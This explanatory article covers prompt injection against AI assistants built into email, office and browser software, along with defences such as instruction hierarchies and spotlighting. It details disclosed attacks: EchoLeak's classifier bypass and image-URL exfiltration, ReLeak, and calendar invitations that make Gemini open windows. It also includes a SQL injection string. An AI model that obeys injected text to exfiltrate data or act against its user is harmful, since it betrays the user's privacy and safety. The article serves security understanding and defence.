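# General-purpose AI models in consumer software: the security risks, and whether AI can defend against them

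## What changes when a general-purpose AI model is built into everyday software?

A general-purpose AI model is a program that handles many kinds of tasks from instructions in ordinary language. Most are large language models, which developers train on enormous collections of text and which generate a continuation of whatever text they receive. The public got to know them as chatbots on their own websites, where a person typed a question and read the answer. Software companies have since built the same models into browsers, email programs, office suites and phones. In these products, the model also processes web pages, messages and documents, many of them written by strangers, and in some products the model can click buttons, send messages or make payments.

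A model that works on the user's content inside an application is usually called an assistant. An agent is an assistant that uses tools to take actions such as clicking, sending, buying or deleting.

Browsers and email programs have always handled material from strangers, and engineers have spent decades making this fairly safe. Franziska Roesner, a security researcher at the University of Washington, recalls that in the 1990s just visiting a bad website could expose a user to attack, whereas people today can safely visit just about any site. Engineers designed those protections assuming that the browser displays a page and the user decides what to do about it, but a built-in AI model makes some of those decisions.

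### From request to action

When a user asks the assistant in an email program to summarise the messages that came in overnight, the program first uses the user's own login to fetch them, including senders, subject lines and text. Similarly, a browser extracts the text of a web page, sometimes along with a screenshot. The extract can include text that human visitors can't see, such as white letters on a white background.

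Next the program assembles the context, which is all the text and images that the model receives at one time. The developer's instructions usually come first, hidden from the user, and say what the assistant is for, what it must refuse and which tools it may call. The user's request and the messages follow. Labels separate these parts, but the model processes them as one sequence and has no reliable way to treat the developer's text as instructions and a stranger's text only as data.

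The model generates its output from the context. The output may be plain text, in this case the summary, which the program displays. It may also be a tool call, a short structured line that names a function and its inputs, such as a mailbox search for a given word or a message to a given recipient. The model cannot search or send anything by itself. The program reads the tool call, runs the function with the user's permissions and adds the result to the context, and the model then generates its next output. One round may be enough for a summary, but a request to deal with the whole inbox can take dozens, and each round can bring in new material from outside.

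OpenAI's *Understanding prompt injections* (2025), an explainer for the company's customers, describes how a similar request could go wrong. In its hypothetical example, a user asks an agent to respond to the overnight email. One message comes from an attacker, and its text leads the model to look for bank statements in the mailbox and share them with the sender. The program correctly fetches the message and adds it to the model's context. The model then produces valid calls to search the mailbox and send the results, and the program carries them out with access the user granted. The attacker needs neither a stolen password nor an error in the program's code.

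### The vocabulary of attack

A system's attack surface is the set of points where an attacker can feed input to it or draw data out of it. In an email program with an assistant, this includes the wording of every incoming message, since anyone who knows the user's address can place text in the context. A trust boundary is a line where material passes from a less trusted source into a part of the system with more authority, and where the program ought to check it. An email program without a model keeps such a boundary between messages and commands. If a stranger writes "forward this to everyone you know", the program displays the sentence and does nothing else. Attackers have crossed that boundary before, notably with attachments that run code, but engineers could find each flaw in the code and fix it. In a program with an assistant, the stranger's sentence crosses the boundary every time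 the program assembles a context.

Prompt injection is text that makes a model follow an attacker's instructions. OpenAI classes it as social engineering, like phishing, but aimed at a machine. In a direct injection, the attacker enters the text into the model's input, as a visitor to a shop's website might do to make the shop's assistant reveal other customers' orders. In an indirect injection, the attacker plants the text in content that the model will read for someone else. The indirect form matters more for consumer software because the attacker has no access to the victim's keyboard but can easily send an email or post a review.

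A jailbreak is a user's attempt to make a model break its developer's rules, for example to get instructions that the developer has forbidden it to give. The same wording can sometimes work for both a jailbreak and an injection, which is one reason people confuse them. But the victims differ, because an injection can be used to rob the user.

Exfiltration means sending private data to a place the attacker can read, such as through an email, a web form, or a request for a web address with the data added to the end. A guard model is an AI model that inspects another model's inputs, outputs or planned actions and can block them. OpenAI says it runs several AI-powered monitors to identify and block prompt injections, alongside training meant to make the main model resist them.

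### What an attacker gains from each degree of access

Google's Chrome browser gives the company's Gemini model several degrees of access in one product. *Android users just got one of Chrome's biggest Gemini upgrades* (Sood, 2026) lists what Gemini could do when it reached Chrome on Android phones across the United States in August. It can summarise the open page, answer questions about it, and draw on Google apps such as Calendar and Keep. For paying subscribers, a feature called Auto Browse also carries out multi-step tasks on the web.

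Even if a model can only summarise a public page, whoever controls text on that page can influence what the user reads and believes. In another of OpenAI's examples, an apartment listing contains an injection that makes the model recommend that apartment regardless of the user's stated preferences. The same method could put a false customer support number into a summary, where users might give it some extra trust because the summary comes from the browser maker. But the attack can only do harm by misleading the user, who may notice that something is wrong. The attacker also has little to steal, as long as the page really is public and the summary window cannot load anything from the attacker's server.

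Connecting an assistant to private sources gives attackers something worth stealing. Android Central's *Gemini in Chrome is on the way* (2026) describes how users can connect Gmail, Calendar and Maps to the assistant, so a single context may hold a stranger's web page alongside the user's emails and appointments. An attacker who gets text into that context still needs a way to get the data out, and ordinary features can come close to providing one. According to Li (2026), in *Google Chrome rolling out 'Suggested by Gemini' autofill*, Chrome has been able since late October 2026 to use Gemini and a user's personal information to fill in much more of a web form than before. Submitting a form sends its contents to whoever runs the site. This isn't evidence of a flaw in the feature, but it does mean that private data can be one click away from reaching an outside party.

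An attacker who targets an AI agent may not need the user to click anything. The Hindustan Times article *Google Chrome can turn your desktop or Android device into an agentic AI machine* reports that Auto Browse can navigate sites, complete forms, book tickets and make restaurant reservations. Subscribers get up to 20 such requests a day on one plan and 200 on a more expensive one. An attacker who takes over one of these tasks gains some of the user's access until the task ends, including logged-in accounts, the address book and perhaps the stored card.

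The University of Washington team, which presented a study of seven agentic browsers in April 2026, gives an example in which a user asks the agent to summarise a safe page. A malicious site is embedded in that page, as an advertisement might be, and contains a hidden instruction to include the embedded content in any summary and enter the summary into a form that submits itself. In a browser without an agent, the two sites would be kept apart by the same-origin policy, a rule dating from 1995 that stops one website from reading or controlling another's content. An agent that can read both sites and type into either can carry data between them. The researchers also describe a delayed version of the attack, which uses the condensed notes that some agents store on what they have processed. The team found notes that mixed information from different sites. An instruction that the agent would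 have rejected on the original page may get through later, once the notes no longer record where it came from.

University of Washington researchers found that browsers that gave their agents fewer permissions were generally safer. Of the seven browsers, Firefox AI Mode was both the least risky and the most limited. The evidence for this ranking is fairly thin, because the team got an attack to work on only one browser, OpenAI's ChatGPT Atlas, and found suitable conditions for similar attacks in three more (Chrome with Gemini, Claude for Chrome and Perplexity's Comet). Still, the result is what one would expect from the request-to-action sequence, since each added permission lets a successful injection do one more thing.

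### Products and users in 2026

Atlas is no longer available. OpenAI launched it in October 2025 and later announced, in *Evolving Atlas into ChatGPT for browser-based agentic work*, that it would stop working on 9 August 2026. The notice directs users to the ChatGPT desktop app and a Chrome extension, which continue to offer the agent functions. It is not known whether the Washington attack would work on these successors.

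Perplexity still offers Comet, which it released in the summer of 2025 and adapted for a folding iPhone in October 2026 (Cubbins, 2026, *Perplexity updates Comet browser with optimization for iPhone Duo*). Google expanded Gemini in Chrome to Latin America, Africa and the Middle East in June 2026, to Android phones in the United States in August, and later that year, with Auto Browse, to subscribers in India, where Chrome has about 89 per cent of the browser market. Agents have also spread well beyond the products designed around them. A comparison of 14 browsers by the Russian analytics firm Smart Ranking found agent functions in ten (CNews, 2026, *74% опрошенных россиян уже использовали встроенные ИИ-функции браузера*). In the established browsers, these are mostly a separate mode or an experiment.

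Counts of users are harder to find, and several of the best-known numbers measure something else. The clearest figure for an assistant inside an existing product comes from Google's chief executive. Pichai (2026), in *Q2 2026 earnings call*, said that more than 140 million people had used Ask YouTube, which answers questions about a video, on the site's viewing page in June. In a Smart Ranking survey of residents of Russian cities with at least 100,000 inhabitants, 74 per cent had used AI functions in their browser during the previous month. That total includes automatic page translation, which is older than the current models and was the most popular function. Forty-four per cent of those users had asked for summaries or answers about a page, a PDF or a video, the kind of request at issue here.

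Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026) reports that 49 per cent of US adults use chatbots, up from 33 per cent in 2024. The survey covers all kinds of chatbots, most of which people visit on purpose. Google claimed a billion users for its Gemini app in October, according to Associated Press' *Google misses revenue expectations, Alphabet stock sinks in early after-hours trading* (2026), but that figure counts users of the app, not of the panel in Chrome. None of these figures shows how many people let an agent act in a browser where they are logged in to their bank. Subscription limits suggest that far fewer people do this than read summaries.

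### What is particular to consumer software

Injections work the same way against assistants used by companies, but companies have administrators. OpenAI lets organisations decide which features their members may use, and its notice about Atlas includes separate instructions for people who manage workplace accounts. At home, one person chooses the settings, grants the permissions and checks the agent's work. OpenAI advises that person to give the agent only the access it needs, make specific requests, read every request for confirmation carefully and watch while the agent operates on a bank's website. This advice is sensible, but following all of it takes up much of the time the agent was supposed to save. David Kohlbrenner, who led the Washington study with Roesner, says that "browser agents aren't ready for the public" and doubts that even fairly knowledgeable users can trust these products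 with their credentials.

Permissions tend to be broad and long-lasting. Someone who connects a mailbox to an assistant to find one flight confirmation gives it access to the whole mailbox, and the connection may still be in place months later when the assistant summarises a recipe from an unknown site. In OpenAI's example, the assistant could reach the bank statements because the user had granted it access to the mailbox for a different purpose.

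Users choose some of these features but not others. Android Central calls Gemini in Chrome opt-in, but AI summaries appear above Google's search results without a request. Southern's *AI Chatbot Use Hits 49%, But Skepticism Stays High* (2026) reports that 60 per cent of American adults read these summaries. Even when a feature has an explicit setting, households cannot easily verify that the software obeys it. In a proposed class action from November 2026, which CNA's *Perplexity AI's Comet browser snoops on users who shut off tracking feature* summarises, users allege that Comet kept collecting the addresses of the sites they visited after they had switched the collection off. The claim is unproven and concerns the vendor's own conduct rather than an outside attack, but few private users could have checked it themselves.

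Attacks can also reach more people, because millions of installations send their contexts to the same model. Wording that works against one user's assistant will probably work against many others. Even an injection that succeeded only once in a thousand attempts would succeed ten thousand times if it reached ten million assistants. Central control also helps the defender, since a vendor that detects a new attack can change the model or its monitors for everybody at once. OpenAI cites the speed of such updates as a main advantage of its AI monitors. This leaves the questions of how large the new risk is, in harm to actual users as well as in laboratory demonstrations, and whether using more AI to monitor the installed AI can contain it.

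## Why can a built-in model be turned against its own user?

An attacker can turn an assistant against the person it works for when four things hold at once:

1. The model receives instructions and data in one stream, and nothing enforces a boundary between them.
2. Strangers can write part of what the model reads.
3. The model works with the user's authority, so it can read what the user can read and often do what the user can do.
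4. The model's output can send data somewhere or change something, such as a file, a calendar or a bank balance.

None of these is a programming error. The single stream comes from how language models work, and the other three are why people want the product. An email assistant that couldn't read incoming messages, see the mailbox or send a reply would be of little use. Where all four hold, an attacker who finds the right wording can reach the user's data or accounts, though how hard that wording is to find varies with the model and its training.

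Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023), in *Not what you've signed up for*, gave the first systematic account of such attacks and named them indirect prompt injection. Until then, researchers had mostly assumed that the attacker was the person typing. The team demonstrated attacks through fetched content on Bing's chat assistant, among others. Drawing on older classifications of computer threats, they sorted the dangers by type of harm: theft of information, fraud, intrusion, malware, manipulated content and loss of service. One example is a worm written in ordinary language, an email whose text leads an assistant to send the same text to other people. Assistants had few tools in early 2023, and the team expected the danger to grow as assistants became more autonomous.

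### Taking one condition away

Developers cannot yet remove the single stream, but they can remove any of the other three conditions, and each removal sharply limits the damage.

An assistant that only polishes the user's own writing has no attacker's text in its context. This is hard to guarantee because people paste in text from elsewhere, and Greshake and colleagues describe an attack in which a website adds a prompt injection to whatever a visitor copies. If the assistant has no access to the user's mailbox, files or logged-in accounts, an attacker can only distort its answers, as already described for summaries of public pages.

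The remaining case is an assistant that reads both private files and strangers' messages but can only show text on the screen. Even a fully successful injection may then give the attacker only a chance to mislead the user. The restriction has to be strict, though, because if the program loads images from web addresses in the model's output, private data can leak through those addresses. *We Are Still Unable to Secure LLMs from Malicious Inputs* (Schneier, 2025) describes a demonstration of such a leak.

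The best-known version of the argument, *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (Willison, 2025), concerns data theft. It warns against combining access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and the ability to communicate externally. Simon Willison, a software developer who coined the term "prompt injection", assumes the missing boundary and considers only whether these three conditions are present. He lists more than a dozen products in which researchers had found this kind of flaw. Vendors fixed almost all of them promptly, usually by blocking the route through which the data left. This is decent evidence that removing one condition works. It also suggests that blocking the route was easier than stopping the model from following the injected text. In 2026 Willison was still adding new products to the same category, including OpenAI's ChatGPT Work.

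An agent that can delete files or pay bills can harm its user without sending the attacker any data, so it might pass Willison's trifecta test and still be dangerous. The fourth condition above therefore includes changing things as well as sending data out.

### Why the cure for SQL injection does not carry over

Willison named prompt injection after SQL injection, an older attack on websites. SQL is a language programs use to query databases. *From Prompt Injection to Web Exploitation* (Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian, 2026) defines SQL injection as an attack that happens when an application puts a user's input into a query without proper validation, so that the database can interpret the input as part of the command. Engineers know how to prevent this, but their method depends on something a language model lacks.

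Suppose a shop's website looks up a customer's orders by email address. A careless programmer builds the query by joining pieces of text:

```
query = "SELECT * FROM orders WHERE email = '" + input + "'"
```

For an ordinary customer, the database receives a harmless command:

```
SELECT * FROM orders WHERE email = 'ana@example.com'
```

Only the quotation marks separate the programmer's command from the visitor's text, and the visitor can type quotation marks too. If someone enters `x' OR '1'='1` instead of an address, the database receives this:

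```
SELECT * FROM orders WHERE email = 'x' OR '1'='1'
```

The second condition is true for every row in the table, so the visitor gets everybody's orders. The fix is a parameterised query:

```
query = "SELECT * FROM orders WHERE email = ?"
run(query, [input])
```

Now the program sends the command with a placeholder, and the database works out the command's structure from that text alone. The program sends the input separately, as a value to compare with the email column. The database treats the string that exposed the whole table earlier as an email address, and the query returns nothing because no customer has that address. This protection works for any input, without anyone having to recognise it as an attack.

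An application that joins "Summarise this message:" to a stranger's email resembles a carelessly built database query. In December 2025 the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the government's authority on computer security, warned against assuming, as many engineers have, that a similar fix must exist. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, written by the NCSC's David C, points out that a database processes commands and values differently, whereas a language model only ever predicts the next token (a word or a fragment of one). The model calculates how likely each possible next token is from all the tokens in the context, including the developer's text, the stranger's email and the labels around them. It does not determine what the command is before the email arrives.

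Shi, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections*, a report from Google DeepMind, put the moment of attack into a formula. With words in place of their symbols, it reads:

```
output = M(combine(user's request, private data, attacker's text))
```

A database call that has been fixed to prevent injection attacks takes the command and the value as separate inputs, but the model takes only one input, and the attacker has written part of it.

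A change of architecture might conceivably give M a second input, but M would still have to use the meaning of the text it processes. The database only needs to compare the visitor's text with a column, so it can treat the text purely as data. A summary has to depend on what the email says, and legitimate content often contains instructions that matter to the task. A message may ask the recipient to move a meeting to three o'clock, and a sports page may tell readers where to click for the score. An assistant that let none of this affect its output would be safe but useless. How the text should affect the output depends on what it means and what the user wants, which a placeholder cannot determine.

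Putting a model in front of a database can reintroduce SQL injection. Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian describe applications in which the model writes the SQL, so a visitor can obtain a harmful query by asking for it in plain language. Parameterised queries don't prevent this, because the attacker influences the command itself rather than a value inserted into it.

David C thinks prompt injection may never have a complete fix like the one for SQL injection. His argument is based on how current models work and doesn't prove that every possible model would be vulnerable. Engineers were slow to adopt the fix for SQL injection even though it was complete. He recalls that SQL injection was first described in the 1990s and peaked around 2010, and that it took a decade of breaches before better defaults made it rare.

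### The confused deputy

The NCSC post recommends thinking of a language model as an "inherently confusable deputy" instead. The phrase adapts an idea from Hardy (1988), *The Confused Deputy*. A confused deputy is a program that someone tricks into using authority they don't have themselves.

Hardy tells a story, which he calls nearly true, about Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Its customers used a compiler, a program that turns source code into something a machine can run. The operators had given the compiler permission to write to its own directory so that it could keep usage statistics there. Users could name a file to receive debugging output, and one user named the company's billing file, which was in the same directory. The operating system let the debugging output overwrite the billing file because the compiler had permission to write there.

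No component had malfunctioned. The compiler had authority from both the operators and the user, and it could not specify which it was relying on when it opened a file. Hardy rejects the obvious patches. Checking for the billing file's name, for instance, would leave other sensitive files exposed, and banning writes to the whole directory would block people who were entitled to write there. His solution is the capability, a single object that identifies a file and carries permission to use it. A user who wants output written somewhere must supply a capability for that place, and the user in the story had none for the billing file.

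An email assistant is in much the same position as the compiler. It uses the user's mailbox login, but the request to search for bank statements comes from a stranger's message, and the mail server can check only the login, which is valid. Tymshare's programmers could find the line of code that wrote the statistics and the line that wrote the debugging output, and could attach a separate permission to each. But an assistant's model produces a tool call in one calculation over the whole context. No particular line of code inside the model is where the stranger's message influences the call, so the programmers can't attach a separate permission there.

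For this reason, David C advises organisations to reduce the likelihood and impact of attacks, and to consider not using a language model where they cannot tolerate the remaining risk. He repeats a rule of thumb from a discussion between Willison and another developer that when a model processes text from a party, its privileges should drop to that party's. This rule puts Hardy's separation into the software around the model, but the model itself remains as easy to confuse as before.

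### Can developers train a boundary into the model?

Since 2024, AI companies have tried to teach models the missing boundary between instructions and data, mainly by training them to rank instructions by source and by marking outside text as data.

*The Instruction Hierarchy* (Wallace, Xiao and colleagues, 2024), a paper from OpenAI, introduced a ranking in which the developer's instructions come first, then the user's, then anything that arrives through a tool, such as a web page. The team trained GPT-3.5 Turbo to follow lower-ranked instructions that were compatible with higher-ranked ones. To do this, they split requests, such as one for a 20-line poem in Spanish, across the ranks and trained the model to answer as if it had received the whole request at once. When instructions conflicted, they trained it to answer as if it had never seen the lower-ranked one. The model became much more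 resistant to attacks, including kinds left out of its training, but the team thought it was probably still vulnerable to powerful ones. A model that ignored all lower-ranked instructions would be more resistant, but they rejected this as a general rule because it would make the model much less useful.

*IH-Challenge* (Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues, 2026) states a more recent version of the ranking as an exact rule. The rule starts with all possible responses and goes through four ranks in order: system, developer, user and tool. At each rank, it keeps only the remaining responses that satisfy that rank's instructions. If none do, it ignores those instructions and keeps all the remaining responses. A program that could apply this rule to ordinary language would be a real boundary, but the model does not execute the rule. During training, a second AI model writes conflicting messages, tries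 them on the current version of the model and revises them. A short program grades the responses, and the training makes those that passed more likely.

The improvement is substantial. Across 16 tests, the average share of cases in which GPT-5 Mini followed the ranking rose from 84.1 to 94.1 per cent. Against human testers who adapted their attacks, it rose from 63.8 to 88.2 per cent. The quality of ordinary answers fell slightly. These are OpenAI's own results for one of its smaller models. The model still failed to follow the ranking in nearly 12 per cent of the human testers' cases, whereas a parameterised query leaves no such share of failures.

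Even a small failure rate matters because attackers can try again. Willison remarks that a product that catches 95 per cent of attacks would get a failing grade in web security. If each attempt had an independent 5 per cent chance of success, an attacker would have a better than even chance of succeeding at least once in 14 attempts.

The ranking also gives a message from the user's bank the same rank as one from a fraudster, because it sorts text by the channel through which it arrives. *Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) reports that no earlier published training method goes beyond three or four levels. The more a model relies on labels, the more harm a wrong label can do. *When Context Gets Root* (2026) points out that if the surrounding software files a stranger's text under a privileged label, the training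 itself gives that text greater influence.

Even correct labels may affect a model's internal processing less than their designers intended. Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, tested this with probes, which are small classifiers applied to a model's internal activity. They trained the probes on identical passages under different labels, so that only the label could make a difference. They then gave four openly available models text that sounded like a user but was labelled as tool output. The probes assigned an average probability of between 76 and 88 per cent to the text being the user's. In a separate test of 1,000 injections, the attack succeeded in 2 per cent of cases where the injected command registered least strongly as the user's, and in 70 per cent where it registered most strongly.

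Ye and colleagues conclude that models resist injections mainly by recognising familiar attacks, and that they judge who is speaking by how the text sounds. The evidence for the second conclusion is good, at least for the mid-sized models they probed. The first conclusion may be too strong, because the OpenAI training also improved resistance to attacks new to the model, and Ye and colleagues did not test that retrained model.

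Marking changes the outside text itself. In *Defending Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks With Spotlighting* (2024), Hines, Lopez and colleagues at Microsoft tested three forms. The simplest puts special symbols before and after the text. A stronger form puts a symbol between all the words, so that "meet me at noon" becomes "meet^me^at^noon". The strongest rewrites the whole text in a code such as base64, which capable models can read. With all three, the developer's instructions tell the model not to obey anything in the marked text. With the stronger forms, the share of 1,000 test documents whose injection took over the response fell from more than 50 per cent to below 2 per cent in the best results. However, the tests used early models, and the injections were variations on a simple order to print one keyword. Nobody had tuned them to defeat the marking.

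An attacker who learns the marker could imitate it, so Hines and colleagues suggest choosing a new one at random each time. The chance of guessing a marker of *k* characters from a set of *N* is one in *N*^*k*, or about one in 780 million for five characters from a set of 60. The program can therefore identify outside text with near certainty. There is still some chance that the model will follow instructions in that text, because the marker and the order to ignore marked instructions are only more tokens in the context.

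The Microsoft team compare the situation to early telephone networks, which sent control tones down the same line as the callers' voices. Some callers learned to reproduce the tones and made free long-distance calls. Telephone companies eventually moved the control signals to a separate channel. The team would like to do the same for language models, but they see no straightforward way to do it with current architectures.

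Developers also cannot count on models to resist attacks better as they improve in general. Shi and colleagues found that models that are better at following instructions are sometimes easier to attack, since an injection is also an instruction. They trained Gemini to be harder to attack without noticeably harming its other abilities. But they do not claim that training alone can solve the problem, because nobody can list all possible attacks in advance.

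### Fraudsters fool people too

A sceptic might reply that this holds AI models to an unfair standard, since being open to deception doesn't alone disqualify a person from handling other people's money. Fraudsters fool employees every day, and companies still employ people. A clerk who pays an invoice because the email sounds like the managing director is judging the sender by style, much as the models did in the probe experiments.

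But defrauding a clerk takes time, which gives people a chance to notice. The clerk may wait for a reply, mention the odd request to a colleague or go home for the night. An agent can search a mailbox and send the results within seconds, often while its user is doing something else.

An attacker with access to the same model can also practise, testing thousands of wordings in private. A fraudster who rings the same clerk forty times with slightly different stories will arouse suspicion. Shi and colleagues describe an attacker who invents private data and user requests, tunes the attack text until it succeeds on as many of these examples as possible, and then uses it on people about whom they know nothing. They worry most about an attack that takes few resources to construct and works on many users at once. Human staff differ in experience and temper, so a story that convinces one clerk may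 fail with the next. Copies of one model are much more alike, although differences in context and some randomness in the output keep them from all responding identically.

Employees and models also differ in accountability. An employee who sends money to a fraudster may face questions from a manager, and will probably be warier next time. A model faces no personal consequences, and one user's bad experience doesn't protect the next user until the vendor learns of it and changes the system. Customers can also hold the employee's organisation responsible, while someone whose assistant has emailed their bank statements to a stranger may find it much less clear whom to turn to.

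Companies know employees will sometimes be fooled, so they cap what one person can pay, require a second signature for large sums and call suppliers back on a number they already have. These rules work however convincing a fraudulent letter is. The comparison with employees is therefore a fair argument for using assistants with similarly narrow authority, but a poor one for giving a single agent access to the user's mailbox, the stored card and the open web.

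## How have assistants in email, office software and browsers been attacked?

Since early 2025, security researchers have found ways to make most of the major assistants act against their users. They attacked real products, but used their own accounts and test data, and they usually gave the vendor time to fix the flaw before publishing. Their results are good evidence of what a criminal could have done, but not of how often criminals have done it.

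### EchoLeak: one email to an office assistant

Microsoft 365 Copilot answers employees' questions about their work. When an employee asks a question, a search program first looks through that person's mailbox, files, shared sites and chat history, and gives the model the passages that seem most relevant to the question. This method is called retrieval-augmented generation. Outsiders can't use a company's Copilot, but they can email an employee who does, and the search program may then give the model text from that email.

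In January 2025 Aim Labs, the research group of the security company Aim Security, built an attack in which one such email made Copilot leak confidential data. *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability* (Ravia, 2025) is the group's own account. Zero-click means that the victim does not have to open the email, follow a link or approve anything. But the attack works only if the victim asks Copilot a question and the search program selects the attacker's email as relevant.

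An attacker can't know in advance what a user will ask, so the team made their email relevant to many questions. Search programs like Copilot's usually cut long texts into passages and pick those closest in meaning to the question. The team wrote a long email with sections on topics staff often ask about, such as onboarding and leave of absence, and put the same instructions in every section. They didn't know exactly how Copilot's search worked, but in their tests it retrieved the email for questions on various subjects.

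Microsoft had a classifier meant to catch prompt injections before they reached Copilot's main model. The team got past it by addressing the instructions to the human recipient and never mentioning AI, which made the message resemble ordinary office correspondence.

Once in the context, the instructions led the model to pick out the most sensitive information there and add it to the end of a web address belonging to the attacker. Copilot can't send email by itself, so the attack used this address to get the information out. Microsoft had anticipated that too, and Copilot deleted links to outside sites from its answers. But its filter recognised only the usual notation for a link and missed a less common one that puts the address on a separate line.

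The attack still needed the victim to click, so the team had the model present the address as an image, which browsers load automatically. The Copilot page could load images only from approved domains. The attacker's server wasn't on the list, but a Microsoft Teams service was, and it would fetch any address passed to it. The victim's browser therefore requested the image through Teams, which contacted the attacker's server using an address that contained the stolen data. The answer on the screen didn't reveal the attack either. Copilot normally names its sources, but the email asked the recipient not to mention it, supposedly for compliance reasons, and Copilot left it out.

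The EchoLeak flaw exposed everything in Copilot's context, including the earlier conversation and any files the search had retrieved. Reddy and Gujral's academic case study, *EchoLeak* (2025), dates Microsoft's first repairs to spring 2025 and the full fix to May. Microsoft made the fix on its own servers, so customers had nothing to install. The details became public on 11 June. Microsoft rated the flaw 9.3 (critical) on the standard ten-point scale for software flaws. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that the US National Vulnerability Database rated it 7.5 (high). Microsoft knew of no customers who had been attacked this way.

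Some claims about EchoLeak go further than the evidence. Reddy and Gujral call it the first real-world exploit of its kind. It targeted a real product, which more than 10,000 businesses had adopted by mid-2024, but the only known thefts were the researchers' own tests. Aim Labs also proposed a new term, "LLM scope violation", for cases where an outsider's text makes a model use data the outsider has no right to. Willison doubts that the pattern is new or needs a name, and Ravia himself says that indirect prompt injection is the best existing category. Hardy's compiler, which wrote to the billing file on a customer's behalf, had much the same flaw. Aim sells protection against such attacks, so it had a commercial interest in presenting the threat as new.

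The technical account is still valuable because it shows how several defences failed together. The link filter and the list of approved domains were ordinary program code, so no wording in the email could change how they worked. They failed because the filter didn't cover every notation for links and the list included a service that forwarded requests. Engineers can close such gaps permanently once they know about them. But a large office suite has many components that fetch web addresses, and a gap in any one of them can be enough for an attacker.

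A related attack, ShadowLeak, targeted Deep Research, a ChatGPT function that can search the web and, with the user's permission, a Gmail account. Hidden text in an email led Deep Research to collect private data from the inbox and visit a web address containing that data. The visit came from OpenAI's servers, so the user's browser and the employer's monitoring software might have recorded nothing. Researchers reported the flaw in June 2025, and OpenAI fixed it in early August. Again, there was no evidence of victims.

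### The same assistant in 2026

*SearchLeak Flaw Exposed Sensitive Data in Microsoft 365 Copilot* (Underhill, 2026) reports that another team found SearchLeak in June 2026, a flaw that could have let attackers steal data from Copilot after a single click. In December, the researchers who found EchoLeak, now at Cato Networks after it bought Aim Security, published three new zero-click attacks on Copilot under the name ReLeak. These attacks tested more directly than SearchLeak whether Microsoft had solved the EchoLeak problem.

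This time they used AI agents to write and test the malicious messages. The entry point was the same as before, an email that Copilot processes in the course of an ordinary request, and the messages again got past Microsoft's injection classifiers. Infosecurity Magazine's *Three Zero-Click Vulnerabilities Discovered in Microsoft 365 Copilot* describes three ways out:

- Copilot put the data into the address of an image, and Microsoft's search engine Bing fetched the image from the attacker's server.
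- Copilot created a document containing such an address, and Microsoft's background systems visited it. The team reproduced this with Word, Excel, PowerPoint and PDF files.
- Copilot ran a short program that sent the data out directly, from an environment that Microsoft had meant to cut off from the network.

The first nearly repeats EchoLeak, with Bing in place of Teams. The second could continue after the user ended the conversation, as Punto Informatico's *ReLeak* explains. The researchers reported the flaws between 29 July and 20 August, and Microsoft patched them between 17 September and 15 November. Microsoft rated the severity of the one flaw with a full public record at 8.6. Cato knew of no affected customers.

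ReLeak suggests that the problem EchoLeak exposed went beyond the few gaps Microsoft closed. The 2026 attacks needed new gaps, but their first step, getting a stranger's email past the classifier and into the model as an instruction, still worked more than a year after EchoLeak was publicly disclosed. As long as that step works, Microsoft has to find every route by which data can leave the system before an attacker finds one.

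### A calendar invitation that opens the windows

EchoLeak needed specialists who could get past a series of safeguards. *Invitation Is All You Need!* (Nassi, Cohen and Yair, 2025) demonstrates attacks on Google's Gemini assistants that need only a laptop and the victim's email address. The attacker sends the victim a calendar invitation, an email or a shared document with instructions in its title or subject line. When the victim asks Gemini about upcoming meetings or recent messages, the instructions enter its context.

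The attack works only if the invitation appears in the victim's calendar. Users can set Google Calendar to show invitations from everyone, only from known senders, or only after the user has responded. The researchers assumed that most people keep the default, which shows every invitation. The stricter settings would stop many strangers, but not a former partner or a colleague, whom the researchers count among the likely attackers.

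Gemini's design included a barrier against this kind of attack. One main model plans the work and passes tasks to specialised agents for the calendar, email, home devices or the phone. Only the main model can start an agent, and each agent's context stays private, so the calendar agent can't open a window. But the calendar agent returns its results, including event titles, to the main model. The team put instructions in those titles to wait until the user said something ordinary, such as "thanks", and then use a different agent. When the user thanked Gemini for reading out the calendar, the main model started the home agent with the user's authority.

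In this way, the researchers switched on a boiler and lights and opened windows in a home they controlled. On Android phones, where Gemini can launch other apps, they made it open a web page that revealed the user's approximate location, start a file download and join a Zoom meeting that streamed the user's video. In another demonstration, they used two invitations to extract data through the browser. The first made Gemini write a web address containing the names of the user's meetings, and the second made it open that address when the user said thanks. The attacker's server received six meeting titles.

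The paper sets out 14 scenarios and rates the risk of each to users:

| Risk | Scenario |
|---|---|
| Critical | Streaming video of the user; opening windows; stealing emails; a worm that spreads through email contacts |
| Very high | Stealing meeting details; phishing |
| High | Abusive messages; switching on the boiler; turning on lights; locating the user |
| Medium | Spam; deleting or adding calendar events; downloading a file |
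| Low | Disinformation |

The researchers demonstrated 11 of the 14 threats themselves. They inferred from their spam demonstration that phishing would work, since the attacker can choose any link. For disinformation, they relied on an earlier demonstration by the security researcher Johann Rehberger, and they described the worm without building it. They state that 73 per cent of the threats rate high or above, but their list has ten of the 14 at that level, or 71 per cent.

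The ratings come from a method that Nassi and colleagues adapted from a security standard for cars. They score the damage in four areas (money, daily life, safety and privacy), and the worst score counts. Opening the windows rates critical because someone could photograph the resident inside. The risk that a burglar might climb in counts as severe, one level lower. For likelihood, they score six factors from 0 to 3, with higher scores for easier attacks, and take the average. By their criteria, most of the attacks score as follows:

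```
equipment 3, expertise 2, opportunity 3, knowledge 2, time 3, user action 2
likelihood = (3 + 2 + 3 + 2 + 3 + 2) / 6 = 2.5
```

An average of 2.4 or more counts as "very likely". If preparing the attack took several days instead of less than one, the average would fall to 2.33 and the critical risks would drop to very high. Engadget's *Researchers hacked Google Gemini to take control of a smart home* reports that Google's Andy Wen described indirect injections as "exceedingly rare" but conceded that the problem would last for some time. His assessment and the team's "very likely" can both be right, because the score measures how easy an attack is, not how many people attempt it.

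The severity scores also depend on some extrapolation. Email theft is rated critical, but the demonstration extracted only the subject line of one email. A more patient attacker could probably have extracted more, though the experiment doesn't show how much.

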